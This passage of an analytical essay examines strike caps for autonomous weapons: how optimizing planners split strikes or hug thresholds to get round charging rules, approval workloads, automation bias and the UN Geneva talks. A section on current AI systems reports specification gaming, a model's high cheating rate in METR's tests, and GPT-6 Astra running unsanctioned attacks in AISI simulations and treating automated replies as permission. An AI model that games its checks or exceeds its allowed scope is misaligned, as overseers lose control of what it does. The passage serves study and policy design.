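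The formula limits an average, so a squadron that made no strikes on half its missions and ten on the other half would satisfy a limit of five. It also usually discounts later strikes. If each step reduces a strike's weight by 1 percent, a strike 100 steps into the mission counts as 0.37 of a strike, and thirteen strikes at that point count as fewer than five. Even with a planner trained to respect a limit, the system still needs a counter that can block the weapon.

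The same logic can lead to threshold-hugging, which means repeatedly acting at the highest level a limit permits. A commander may set a cap of five strikes an hour to allow for a bad day, and the planner may then make five every hour, or 120 a day. An officer might make only two because the fighting is dying down, but the planner will do that only if its objective rewards restraint. People can drift into the same habit, as Michael Schmitt feared Israeli officers might with their daily limit on the number of civilians they could endanger.

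A planner that aims for exactly the damage its orders allow also leaves no margin for error. If it overshoots as often as it undershoots, it will exceed the limit on about half its missions.

### Splitting one strike into three

Suppose officers get tired of requests about minor strikes, so headquarters changes the cap to count only strikes expected to destroy ten or more objects, such as vehicles or fuel tanks. The planner then has to attack a depot with 24 fuel tanks. One large strike would count toward the squadron's cap of five, but three strikes on eight tanks each would do the same damage without counting toward it.

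This is decomposition, and the planner will choose it whenever the extra munitions subtract fewer points than the saved strike is worth. At a shadow price of four points, with two extra munitions at one point each, splitting gains two points. The squadron could destroy twenty depots this way in an hour with an official count of zero.

The fault lies in the charging rule, which says how much of the cap each action uses up. If *c*(*a*) is the charge for action *a*, splitting never saves any of the cap as long as, for every pair of actions,

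*c*(*a* and *b* together) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *c*(*b*)

This condition requires the charge for a combined action to be at most the sum of the charges for its parts. The depot rule breaks it because the charge is one for the combined strike and zero for each of its parts.

| Charging rule | One strike on 24 tanks | Three strikes on 8 tanks each | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count strikes on ten or more objects | 1 | 0 | Splitting |
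| Square the number of objects | 576 | 192 | Splitting |
| Count every strike | 1 | 3 | Combining |
| Ten per strike plus one per object | 34 | 54 | Combining |
| One per object | 24 | 24 | Neither |

Drafters may choose the second rule because they want severe strikes to count disproportionately more against the cap, but squaring the damage makes three medium strikes count less than one severe strike.

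Counting every strike passes the test, but it rewards planners for making each strike as large as possible. This is a problem for bombers but much less so for single-use drones, whose warheads limit the damage each release can do. For a squadron of such drones, few rules would work better than a plain count of weapon releases. A force with weapons of very different sizes needs a cap that weights each strike by damage.

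The condition covers only splitting within the action class, so the planner can still switch to targets that the cap leaves out.

### Damage budgets and what they miss

A cumulative damage budget adds up the damage each strike is expected to do and stops the force when the total reaches a limit, such as 100 destroyed objects a day. It passes the test with equality, so a planner can't lower the total by splitting strikes or combining them.

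Israel's short-lived limit of 500 endangered civilians a day was a budget of this kind. Officers could approve strikes that each risked up to 20 civilians, according to Ynet's account of the *New York Times* investigation. At that maximum, the daily limit allowed 25 strikes.

But a budget is only as reliable as the estimates charged to it. The investigation found that the military often relied on a simplistic statistical model that judged the risk to civilians mainly from mobile phone activity across broad areas. An optimizing planner makes estimation errors more harmful because it favors strikes whose damage is underestimated. Suppose there are 100 possible strikes, each of which would destroy ten objects. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of three. If a planner picks the ten strikes with the lowest estimates, those estimates will average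 about 4.8. The planner will charge the budget 48 while the squadron destroys 100 objects, even though nobody has manipulated the estimates.

Even accurate estimates leave several things out.

A squadron that has reached its cap can pass a target's coordinates to an artillery battery that has a separate cap or none. A rule that counts each strike against the unit that releases the weapon is simple to enforce, but the strike then doesn't count toward the squadron's cap, even though the squadron's planner chose the target. The brigade needs its own cap covering the combined total for every unit the planner can task.

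**Indirect effects.** A destroyed transformer counts as one object against the cap, even if its loss cuts off a city's water supply. A planner that maximizes military effect per unit of budget will tend to select such targets because they use so little of it.

Jamming a radar, massing drones at the border or flying toward a command post destroys nothing, so it doesn't count against a damage budget. But the other side may regard any of these actions as preparation for an attack.

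A cap on the number of targets counts ten trucks and ten early-warning radars the same. Drafters could make each radar count for more, but no ratio is convincing, because enough trucks would always add up to one radar. An approval threshold for radars is better than a heavier weighting.

### Depositors, home buyers and states

People respond to thresholds in much the same way. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. In 2012, the former House Speaker Dennis Hastert began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time after his bank asked about a series of $50,000 withdrawals. Prosecutors counted at least 106 of these smaller withdrawals, totaling $952,000, or about $8,980 each. Banks have to add up a customer's cash transactions within a business day, which catches same-day splitting, but Hastert spread his withdrawals over more than two years.

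Congress dealt with this by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, an offense known as structuring. Hastert pleaded guilty to it in 2015. The offense depends on intent, which investigators must infer from patterns. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. An army that treated every run of small strikes as a disguised large strike would also raise many false alarms, because plenty of targets really are small.

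Taxes show how much the design of a threshold matters. Until December 2014, someone who bought a British home for £250,000 paid 1 percent in stamp duty, or £2,500. At one pound more, the rate was 3 percent of the whole price, or about £7,500. The economists Michael Best and Henrik Kleven found that sales clustered just below such thresholds and were unusually scarce just above them, a pattern known as bunching. The government then changed the tax so that each rate applied only to the part of the price above its threshold, which meant the extra pound added five pence to the tax instead of about £5,000.

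Separate software, written by people who have no stake in the planner's performance, should estimate the damage that counts against the budget. A planner that estimates the damage from its own strikes can adjust the figure to suit the cap, much as self-employed taxpayers can adjust the income they report. In 2010 the economist Emmanuel Saez found that the reported incomes of self-employed Americans clustered at the level where a large tax credit reaches its maximum. Employees, whose wages are reported by someone else, showed no such pattern.

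States also divide large actions into steps that are each too small to justify a war, a practice called salami tactics. From late 2013 to 2015, China created about 3,200 acres of artificial land on seven reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands, by the US Defense Department's count, and no single load of sand gave its rivals a good reason to fight. A government that does this has chosen to test its opponent. A planner could send the same message without its commanders knowing, if their log listed each strike on the depot as minor. The enemy would see a destroyed depot and have no reason to treat it as three minor strikes.

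### What current AI systems do

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a goal without achieving what its author intended. It has a long history in reinforcement learning. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

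More capable systems still do this. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting flaws in the test or using strategies that the task disallowed. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model tested with the same setup.

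METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
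| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures robust and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If an army's evaluators score a planner by the targets it destroys and check only that its strike count never exceeds five, a planner that splits its strikes will get a top score. The evaluators need to decide before testing that such a plan counts as a failure.

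The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for a different problem, systems that act outside their permitted scope. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which another AI simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope.

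Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring a signed permit for each strike would prevent that mistake. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

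One of these systems played a video game, and the others were general-purpose language models working on software and cybersecurity tasks. None was a weapons planner. A planner that solves a fixed equation over a list of targets has far fewer options than a language model with a computer, so the rates don't apply to it. The two recent tests also examined rule-breaking, whereas a planner that splits strikes obeys its rules exactly. The best evidence for strike-splitting is still the arithmetic of the charging rule, which applies to any competent optimizer.

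### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to fix how actions count against the cap, either by counting every weapon release or by counting each action in proportion to the damage it does. Other remedies can address part of the remaining problem.

**Penalties that start before the threshold** can lead the planner to keep some strikes in reserve. Suppose its objective subtracts one point for the first strike in an hour, three for the second, then five, seven and nine. With the eight vehicles scored from 9 down to 2, the first three strikes each yield a net gain, but the fourth would gain six points and lose seven. The planner therefore stops at three and keeps two in reserve. If the vehicles were worth 20 points each, it would use all five strikes, so the hard cap is still needed alongside the penalty.

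Early penalties are also difficult to use in training. Belouadah and colleagues tested one method that adds a steeply growing penalty as the cost nears the limit, and it ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. They note that the method needs to start from a policy that already meets the limit. A fixed table of penalties in a planner's objective avoids that difficulty, but somebody has to choose the penalties.

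**Graduated limits** reduce the reward for stopping just short of a line, as the stamp duty reform did. A squadron might destroy up to 40 objects a day on its own authority, need its duty officer's approval from 40 to 70, and need the brigade's approval beyond that. The steps should apply to the running total, because applying them to each strike separately would reward splitting one strike into several, for the same reason that squaring does.

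Randomized audits make splitting easier to detect because each part of a split attack might be reviewed. If an officer reviews a random 10 percent of strikes below the threshold before release, she will see at least one part of a three-part attack 27 percent of the time. Over ten such attacks, the chance rises to 96 percent. But one strike on eight fuel tanks looks harmless by itself, so she also needs to see what else the planner has scheduled nearby. Audits alone won't deter the planner, which will keep splitting attacks unless someone uses the findings to rewrite the rule or retrain the software.

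**Review of whole plans** addresses decomposition most directly. The approver looks at everything the squadron will destroy during the mission, however many strikes that takes. Headquarters can also run the planner with and without the cap. In the vehicle example, the cap cuts the plan's value from 44 to 35, so it is restraining the planner. If the depot plan destroys 24 tanks either way, the cap has no effect on that attack and the charging rule needs review.

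Reviewing a plan's total expected damage works best for missions that people plan hours ahead. A planner that revises its targets every minute has no finished plan to review, so headquarters could require a new review whenever the expected damage grows more than 20 percent beyond the approved total. The planner will tend to use that margin too, so the approver should judge each plan as if its expected damage were already 20 percent higher.

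## What human approval adds when a cap is reached

Most remedies for a badly designed cap have a person check something, such as a sixth strike, a whole plan or a random sample. When the border squadron reaches its cap, its software sends the duty officer a request. If she approves every request without checking it, the cap adds only a short delay.

### What a useful approval needs

The officer needs enough time to investigate the request, not just read it. Like the Patriot crews, she needs information from outside the software she is checking. A blurry image that caused the drone's error may mislead her too, but a call to a nearby observation post might reveal the error.

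The officer asked for approval when a cap is reached must be free to refuse. At a Pentagon briefing in March 2026 on the new war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" and told the troops to fight without hesitation. An officer who has heard that may expect trouble if she holds up a strike. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists haste, lack of access to the underlying data, and a culture that rewards speed over verification among the causes of failed oversight.

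Finally, the requests have to be few enough for the person approving them to consider each one. Their number depends mainly on where the commander sets the cap.

### How the cap sets the workload

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, or one every 86 seconds on average. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure at the same briefing (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Defense One (2026) attributes the figure to fact sheets and statements by US military units.

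The 86-second figure is an average interval between targets and doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing them. Caine said planners had worked on this set of targets for months, and in some cases years. Neither source gives the number of people who approved strikes, and many could have worked in parallel.

The figure is still useful for estimating how many officers a cap would require at that tempo. Suppose an autonomous force finds 1,000 targets a day at an even rate, and every strike above an hourly cap needs approval.

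| Cap per hour | Strikes a day without approval | Requests a day | Officers on duty, 5 minutes per request | Officers on duty, 20 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 120 | 880 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 | 480 | 520 | 2 | 8 |
| 40 | 960 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

With a cap of 40, one officer can review every request carefully, but she never reviews 96 percent of the strikes. A cap of five gets most strikes reviewed if the army supplies enough officers. If a commander sets a low cap and assigns only one officer, that officer will probably approve requests too quickly to review them carefully.

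Requests also arrive in bunches. An officer who spends five minutes on each could in theory handle twelve an hour. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before she starts on one is 2.5 minutes at six requests an hour and 27.5 minutes at eleven. She will be tempted to shorten her reviews well before the average workload exceeds her capacity.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Automation bias could lead an officer to approve a strike on a farm truck that the machine has misidentified as a tank, while algorithm aversion could lead her to block a strike on a real one.

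Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right.

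People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity may make people more trusting, though the differences are modest and changing an answer was sometimes the right choice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of the easier rounds, and the civilians in 18.2 percent. This is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the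 test three years after the civilians did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of these rounds. This figure is doubtful, but it would be a serious problem if officers blocked valid strikes that often.

The analysis is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, but it has 516 rounds, close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to count keeping a correct answer as rejecting advice.

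In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An approving officer usually sees the software's label first, which may make her more likely to accept it. An army could use the experiments' sequence by showing her the image, asking what she sees and only then revealing the label.

Experts may also be less prone to automation bias than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fit their work, and three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Several of the studies that found bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer.

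But Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a drone is right 99 times in 100, the officer may approve dozens of good requests before she sees a bad one, and by then she may have stopped looking closely.

Brigade headquarters could measure how often the approving officer catches the software's errors by occasionally sending her false requests that can't release a weapon. If she refused 40 out of 50, her true rate of catching such errors would probably be between 66 and 90 percent. The test is informative only if the planted errors resemble the software's real ones, and headquarters should keep them rare so that they don't add much to her workload.

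### Testimony from Gaza and Ukraine

The best-known reports of very short reviews come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied that the program chose targets and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

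*Signals in the Noise* treats reviews lasting only seconds as documented cases of failed oversight. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the accounts of such reviews were probably wrong. They attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. The testimony is anonymous and does not record how long reviews usually took, so it can show that some officers remember rushing but not how common this was. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a stricter standard from commanders would have helped more than giving the officers more time.

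Accounts from Ukraine mostly describe the speed of the whole targeting process. Developers of GIS Arta, software that assigns artillery to targets, have claimed that it cut the time from spotting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to about one. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show how much of that minute anyone spent checking the target.

### The five-second proposal

The advocacy group ARI wants Congress to write its five-second pause before an engagement into law. The pause would apply to non-time-critical lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships and vehicles. Defenses against incoming munitions would be exempt. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress.

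ARI bases the number mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven.

The evidence points to a longer minimum. In the driving experiment that ARI cites, 34 people watched animated traffic for one to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the scene. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after seven to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In another experiment, drivers with four seconds' warning looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at 47 percent. A driver only has to understand the road ahead, while an approving officer may have to work out who is in a vehicle and whose territory it is on.

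ARI argues that in the Patriot shootdowns, less than ten seconds was too little time for a trained operator to override the system, yet it proposes only five seconds. It accepts that this wouldn't guarantee meaningful oversight and calls it a minimum that commanders can build on. It also wants better training, screens that show the basis for a recommendation, and a command culture that expects officers to question it.

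In five seconds, a person can notice an obvious mistake, such as targeting a truck with a red cross on its roof, but can't call an observation post or check whether a radar signal comes from the ship in the picture.

The case for the rule is that a five-second pause would hardly slow a campaign with one target every 86 seconds, and a vehicle at 50 kilometers an hour moves only about 70 meters in five seconds. ARI concedes that the pause would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. The exclusions cover the clearest cases, but commanders would probably use the waiver when two drone forces attack each other at close range.

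The waiver is a bigger weakness than the length of the pause. Commanders are most likely to use it in a crisis, when an unreviewed strike could do the most harm, and Congress may learn of it too late to respond. A waiver should at least specify the mission it covers and expire when that mission ends.

ARI also doesn't specify what happens if the officer doesn't respond. It says the rule would make human approval the normal case, which implies that silence means no. But if the rule requires only a five-second delay, a contractor could satisfy it with a countdown that ends in a strike even if nobody is at the screen.

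### When nobody answers

Iranian air defenders had a strict rule for this situation on January 8, 2020, when one of their crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defenders were expecting retaliation.

In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators found that the crew had moved its missile launcher and failed to realign it properly. This put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator reported the target to his coordination center, but the message never got through. About 20 seconds later, he fired a missile without having received an answer. He fired a second about half a minute after the first.

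The procedure did not authorize operators to fire if they couldn't reach the center and had no order to fire. These findings come from Iran, whose forces fired, and a Canadian government team criticized Iran for not supporting its account with enough evidence. The team found no sign that the attack was premeditated.

If the Iranian account is right, the default was correct, but it existed only as an instruction. A launcher that required a signed permit for each shot would have stayed locked when the message failed. The approval would probably also have been useful, because the coordination center was better placed to know that airliners were taking off.

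The same lock could have left the crew helpless against a real cruise missile. Air defenders therefore face a harder choice than the border squadron, whose drones can usually keep watching a vehicle while they wait for approval. An unanswered request for approval should count as a refusal when the target is people, territory or anything that might be an aircraft, but not when it is a confirmed missile.

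A backup approver makes it less likely that a request will go unanswered. If each of two officers is reachable 80 percent of the time, and their absences are unrelated, at least one is reachable 96 percent of the time. Jamming can cut off both at once, so the second officer should use a different communications link. The software should also record whether each request was refused, unanswered or never delivered, since many unanswered requests suggest too few officers and many undelivered ones suggest a radio problem.

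### One strike, a batch or a higher cap

Suppose the squadron has reached its cap and has 20 more targets. The officer could approve them one by one, approve them as a list, or raise the cap by 20.

| Type of approval | What she considers | Decisions | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strikes | Each target shortly before the attack | 20 | The combined effect of all 20 |
| A batch | A list of named targets | 1 | A bad target on a long list, or one that has changed since |
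| A higher cap | The general situation | 1 | Every individual target |

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 20 strikes needs 100 minutes. Reviewing strikes one at a time gives her the most recent information, and it is the right method for a target that is near a border or could be a nuclear launcher. But she may approve 20 sensible strikes without noticing that together they cut off a city.

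A batch makes that pattern easier to see. It works best for fixed targets that planners have studied in advance, as in much of the opening attack on Iran. But she may approve the list without reading it, as Citigroup's trader did with his 711 warnings. If 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong, a list of 20 has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, and a list of 50 has a 64 percent chance. She should therefore be able to remove individual targets, and the software should put the doubtful ones at the top. She also won't see later changes, such as a bus on a bridge that was empty when she approved the list.

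Raising the cap is the quickest option, and it can be reasonable if an invasion has clearly begun and the drones have identified targets accurately so far. The officer has to judge whether the situation still calls for the original limit, which depends on the enemy's intentions and any talks under way. A duty officer watching drone video usually knows little about either, so a more senior commander should make that decision.

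## Unilateral limits, international rules and verification

A government can impose a cap on its own forces unilaterally or agree on one with other governments. No well-known public policy or treaty contains such a cap yet. National policies limit where, when and against what autonomous weapons may fire, but not how often. The closest any international text has come to one is a phrase in a draft from UN talks in Geneva.

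### American and British policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so has to stop or get further input from its operator. A drone still searching for a target when its hour runs out therefore needs a person's input to continue, as the border squadron does after its fifth strike. The directive sets no limit on the number of engagements, but it allows other operational constraints, so a commander could add a cap without a change in policy.

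Most autonomous weapons also need a special review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new type before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The review covers a weapon's design and planned use, whereas a cap involves a person during the fighting.

The exceptions for defense are fairly narrow. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from the review if it protects an occupied base, ship or vehicle from time-critical or saturation attacks, or if it defends deployed uncrewed vehicles. In both cases it may target only equipment, not people. These terms come from the 2023 edition, and officials may have changed them in the review that the White House ordered in 2026.

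In Britain the debate is about whether a person has to select each target. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. If limits are enough, nobody needs to choose each target, and a cap on autonomous strikes could be one of those limits. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The lack of a definition would make a British cap hard to apply, because officers would have to know which strikes count towards it.

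### Pledges on nuclear use

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it doesn't mention the warning and intelligence software that informs the decision. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then.

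Each pledge is an approval threshold that allows no exceptions, the kind of sharp line that Schelling thought opponents could recognize. But none of them covers a conventional drone attack on an early-warning radar, which could also lead to nuclear use.

It has been hard to get other countries to make even this simple promise. The United States included it in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then left it out of the version that other countries endorsed that November. A numerical cap on conventional strikes would restrict weapons that armies use every day, so countries would presumably find it harder to agree on one.

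### The count in the Geneva draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (December 18, 2025) says states should restrict the scale of an operation, including target types, duration, area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The group had already recommended limits on target types, duration and scope in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

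The measure is meant to let the people responsible for a weapon anticipate and control its effects, as the laws of war require. Those laws protect civilians and limit suffering, but they don't prevent escalation. A hundred strikes on tanks could all be lawful and still start a larger war. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 mentions escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, but the Geneva draft has no measure aimed at either.

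The measure is also incomplete as a cap. It uses "should" rather than "must" and sets no number or time window. It doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each drone or the whole force, who may approve more engagements, or what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. A state could allow each of its drones 1,000 engagements a day and still claim to have followed it.

### The final report of September 2026

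The expert group adopted its final report by consensus at a session that began on September 4, 2026, and ran past midnight. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is non-binding, and the director of the Stop Killer Robots campaign complained that states had substantially weakened it in the last hours.

Public statements don't show whether the phrase about the number of engagements survived. A day before the deadline, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said he had split one of the measures on human control in two and kept both halves. The transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), doesn't make clear which measure he meant, but his description would fit the one containing that phrase, because that measure starts with a general duty and then lists specific limits.

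The statements after adoption, recorded in an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, are less encouraging. Austria said that the outcome had "important paragraphs deleted". Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. The limit on engagements was guidance of this kind. But in den Bosch told the meeting that the report still included relevant measures on control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists cuts to language on design, ethics, predictability and traceability, but not to the limit on engagements. The limit can be cited as agreed language only if it appears in the adopted report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

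Another, clearer loss is the December draft's measure that states should ensure a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. A cap is such a parameter, so states following the measure would have had to prevent software from raising its own limit. The measure was apparently still in the text on the last afternoon, when Türkiye recorded its interpretation of the paragraph. A week later, France listed the subject among the elements missing from the report.

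The definition of an autonomous weapon could create a loophole too. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained how the definition treats groups of targets. It covers a weapon that picks individual objects from a class, such as tanks, but seems to exclude one sent against a particular formation that officers have identified themselves. If a treaty capped only weapons that meet this definition, officers could avoid the cap by naming a formation of forty tanks as the target and letting forty drones attack it.

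### What governments want

The main positions are in the two sets of transcripts, Reuters, and the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC takes part in the talks but has no vote.

| | New binding rules | Human control and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers national guidelines | Wants flexibility on human judgment and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
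| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | Accepts human control, but each state should decide its form |
| China | Supports developing rules within the convention, by consensus | Said little about specific measures that week |
| Türkiye | Opposes using the group's work as a step toward them | Rejects constant direct control and any duty to share source code |
| Austria | Wants to negotiate a protocol now | Humans must always remain in control |
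| ICRC | Wants a treaty, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Wants to keep the detailed measures on human control |

Türkiye also stated that weapons may act by themselves within parameters a person has authorized, including for self-protection. A cap fits that description, since a person authorizes the squadron's first five strikes in advance. But "self-protection" can be read as broadly as any self-defense exemption, and a state could apply it to strikes on launchers.

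The ICRC's proposals would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would protect a civilian bus that had carried soldiers that morning. It would do little to prevent escalation, because it would still allow attacks on early-warning radars, which are also military by nature.

The convention's Review Conference took up the experts' report in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one of those three could block it.

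The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no*. The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty remains possible.

States are very unlikely to agree on a common numerical limit. Opponents might at most accept a duty for each state to set its own, as the American market access rule requires of brokers. Russia already argues that states should choose the form of control themselves. Such a rule would let a state set a uselessly high limit, but someone would at least have to set one, and someone else would have to explain it after an accident.

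### Whether a state gains by limiting itself alone

A state that doesn't want to wait until 2028 must decide whether a cap is worth having while its rival has none. In the branching model, Blue's cap of five reduced an accidental exchange from 1,312 attacks to 14, even though Red had no cap. In an invasion, the cap only held Blue back. The decision depends on how likely each kind of crisis is and how much harm the delay would do.

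Suppose Blue's government considers every attack by either side equally harmful. In an accident, the cap prevents 1,298 attacks. Suppose that in an invasion it does as much harm as 5,000 attacks, because Blue loses territory while its drones wait. If *p* is the chance that a given crisis is an accident, the cap is worthwhile when

1,298*p* > 5,000(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be above 79 percent. If an officer can approve strikes fast enough to cut the harm in an invasion to 500, *p* only has to exceed 28 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a state should spend money on officers and radio links before worrying about its rival's promises.

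A mutual cap adds protection in one situation where a unilateral cap can't, when Red's machines keep escalating whatever Blue does. If Red's software is escalating by itself, Red's leaders benefit from the cap as much as Blue does, though leaders who want the attack will lift their own cap with or without a treaty. An agreement to protect both sides from faults in their own software is easier to reach than one that asks an aggressor to hold back.

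Cheating on a cap also brings less advantage than cheating on most arms treaties. A state that secretly builds extra missiles gains a lead that may take its rival years to close, but if Red secretly ignores its cap, Blue can raise its own as soon as an officer notices. This doesn't hold when the first salvo decides the fight, as in the naval examples, because Blue would notice too late. Two fleets within missile range of each other therefore shouldn't rely on a mutual cap.

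There is a good precedent for moving first without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas land bases and surface ships, with small exceptions. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and both sides removed thousands of weapons from their forces. However, the pledges included no verification, and American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out all of its pledges. Relations were also unusually friendly at the time, and both governments wanted to get rid of weapons they no longer had much use for.

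### Announcing a cap

A cap limits accidents even if it is secret. Announcing it could also convince a rival that a burst of fire is probably a malfunction and not the start of a war. But the rival could also learn from the announcement exactly how large an attack has to be before the drones stop and wait for human approval.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a statement believable. Leaders can accept a loss at once, for instance by moving troops, or they can arrange to suffer one later if they break their word. Announcing a cap involves almost no immediate loss, so a state that intends to ignore the cap can announce it too. The cap becomes believable only if a breach would embarrass the government, which requires that someone can detect the breach.

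A declaration alone can achieve little. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Western governments generally didn't believe the promise or change their plans because of it, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

A public promise that drones won't strike across the border without approval helps an invader very little, because the drones can still fire at anything that crosses. The hourly limit is better kept secret, as with interceptions, though a government could still disclose that it has one.

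Publishing a limit also creates a risk that a rival will take an increase during a crisis as a threat. The government could reduce that risk by stating beforehand what would lead it to raise the limit, such as a confirmed border crossing by ground forces. The rival would then be less alarmed by an increase it expected and could treat an unexpected one as a real warning.

### Verifying a number held in software

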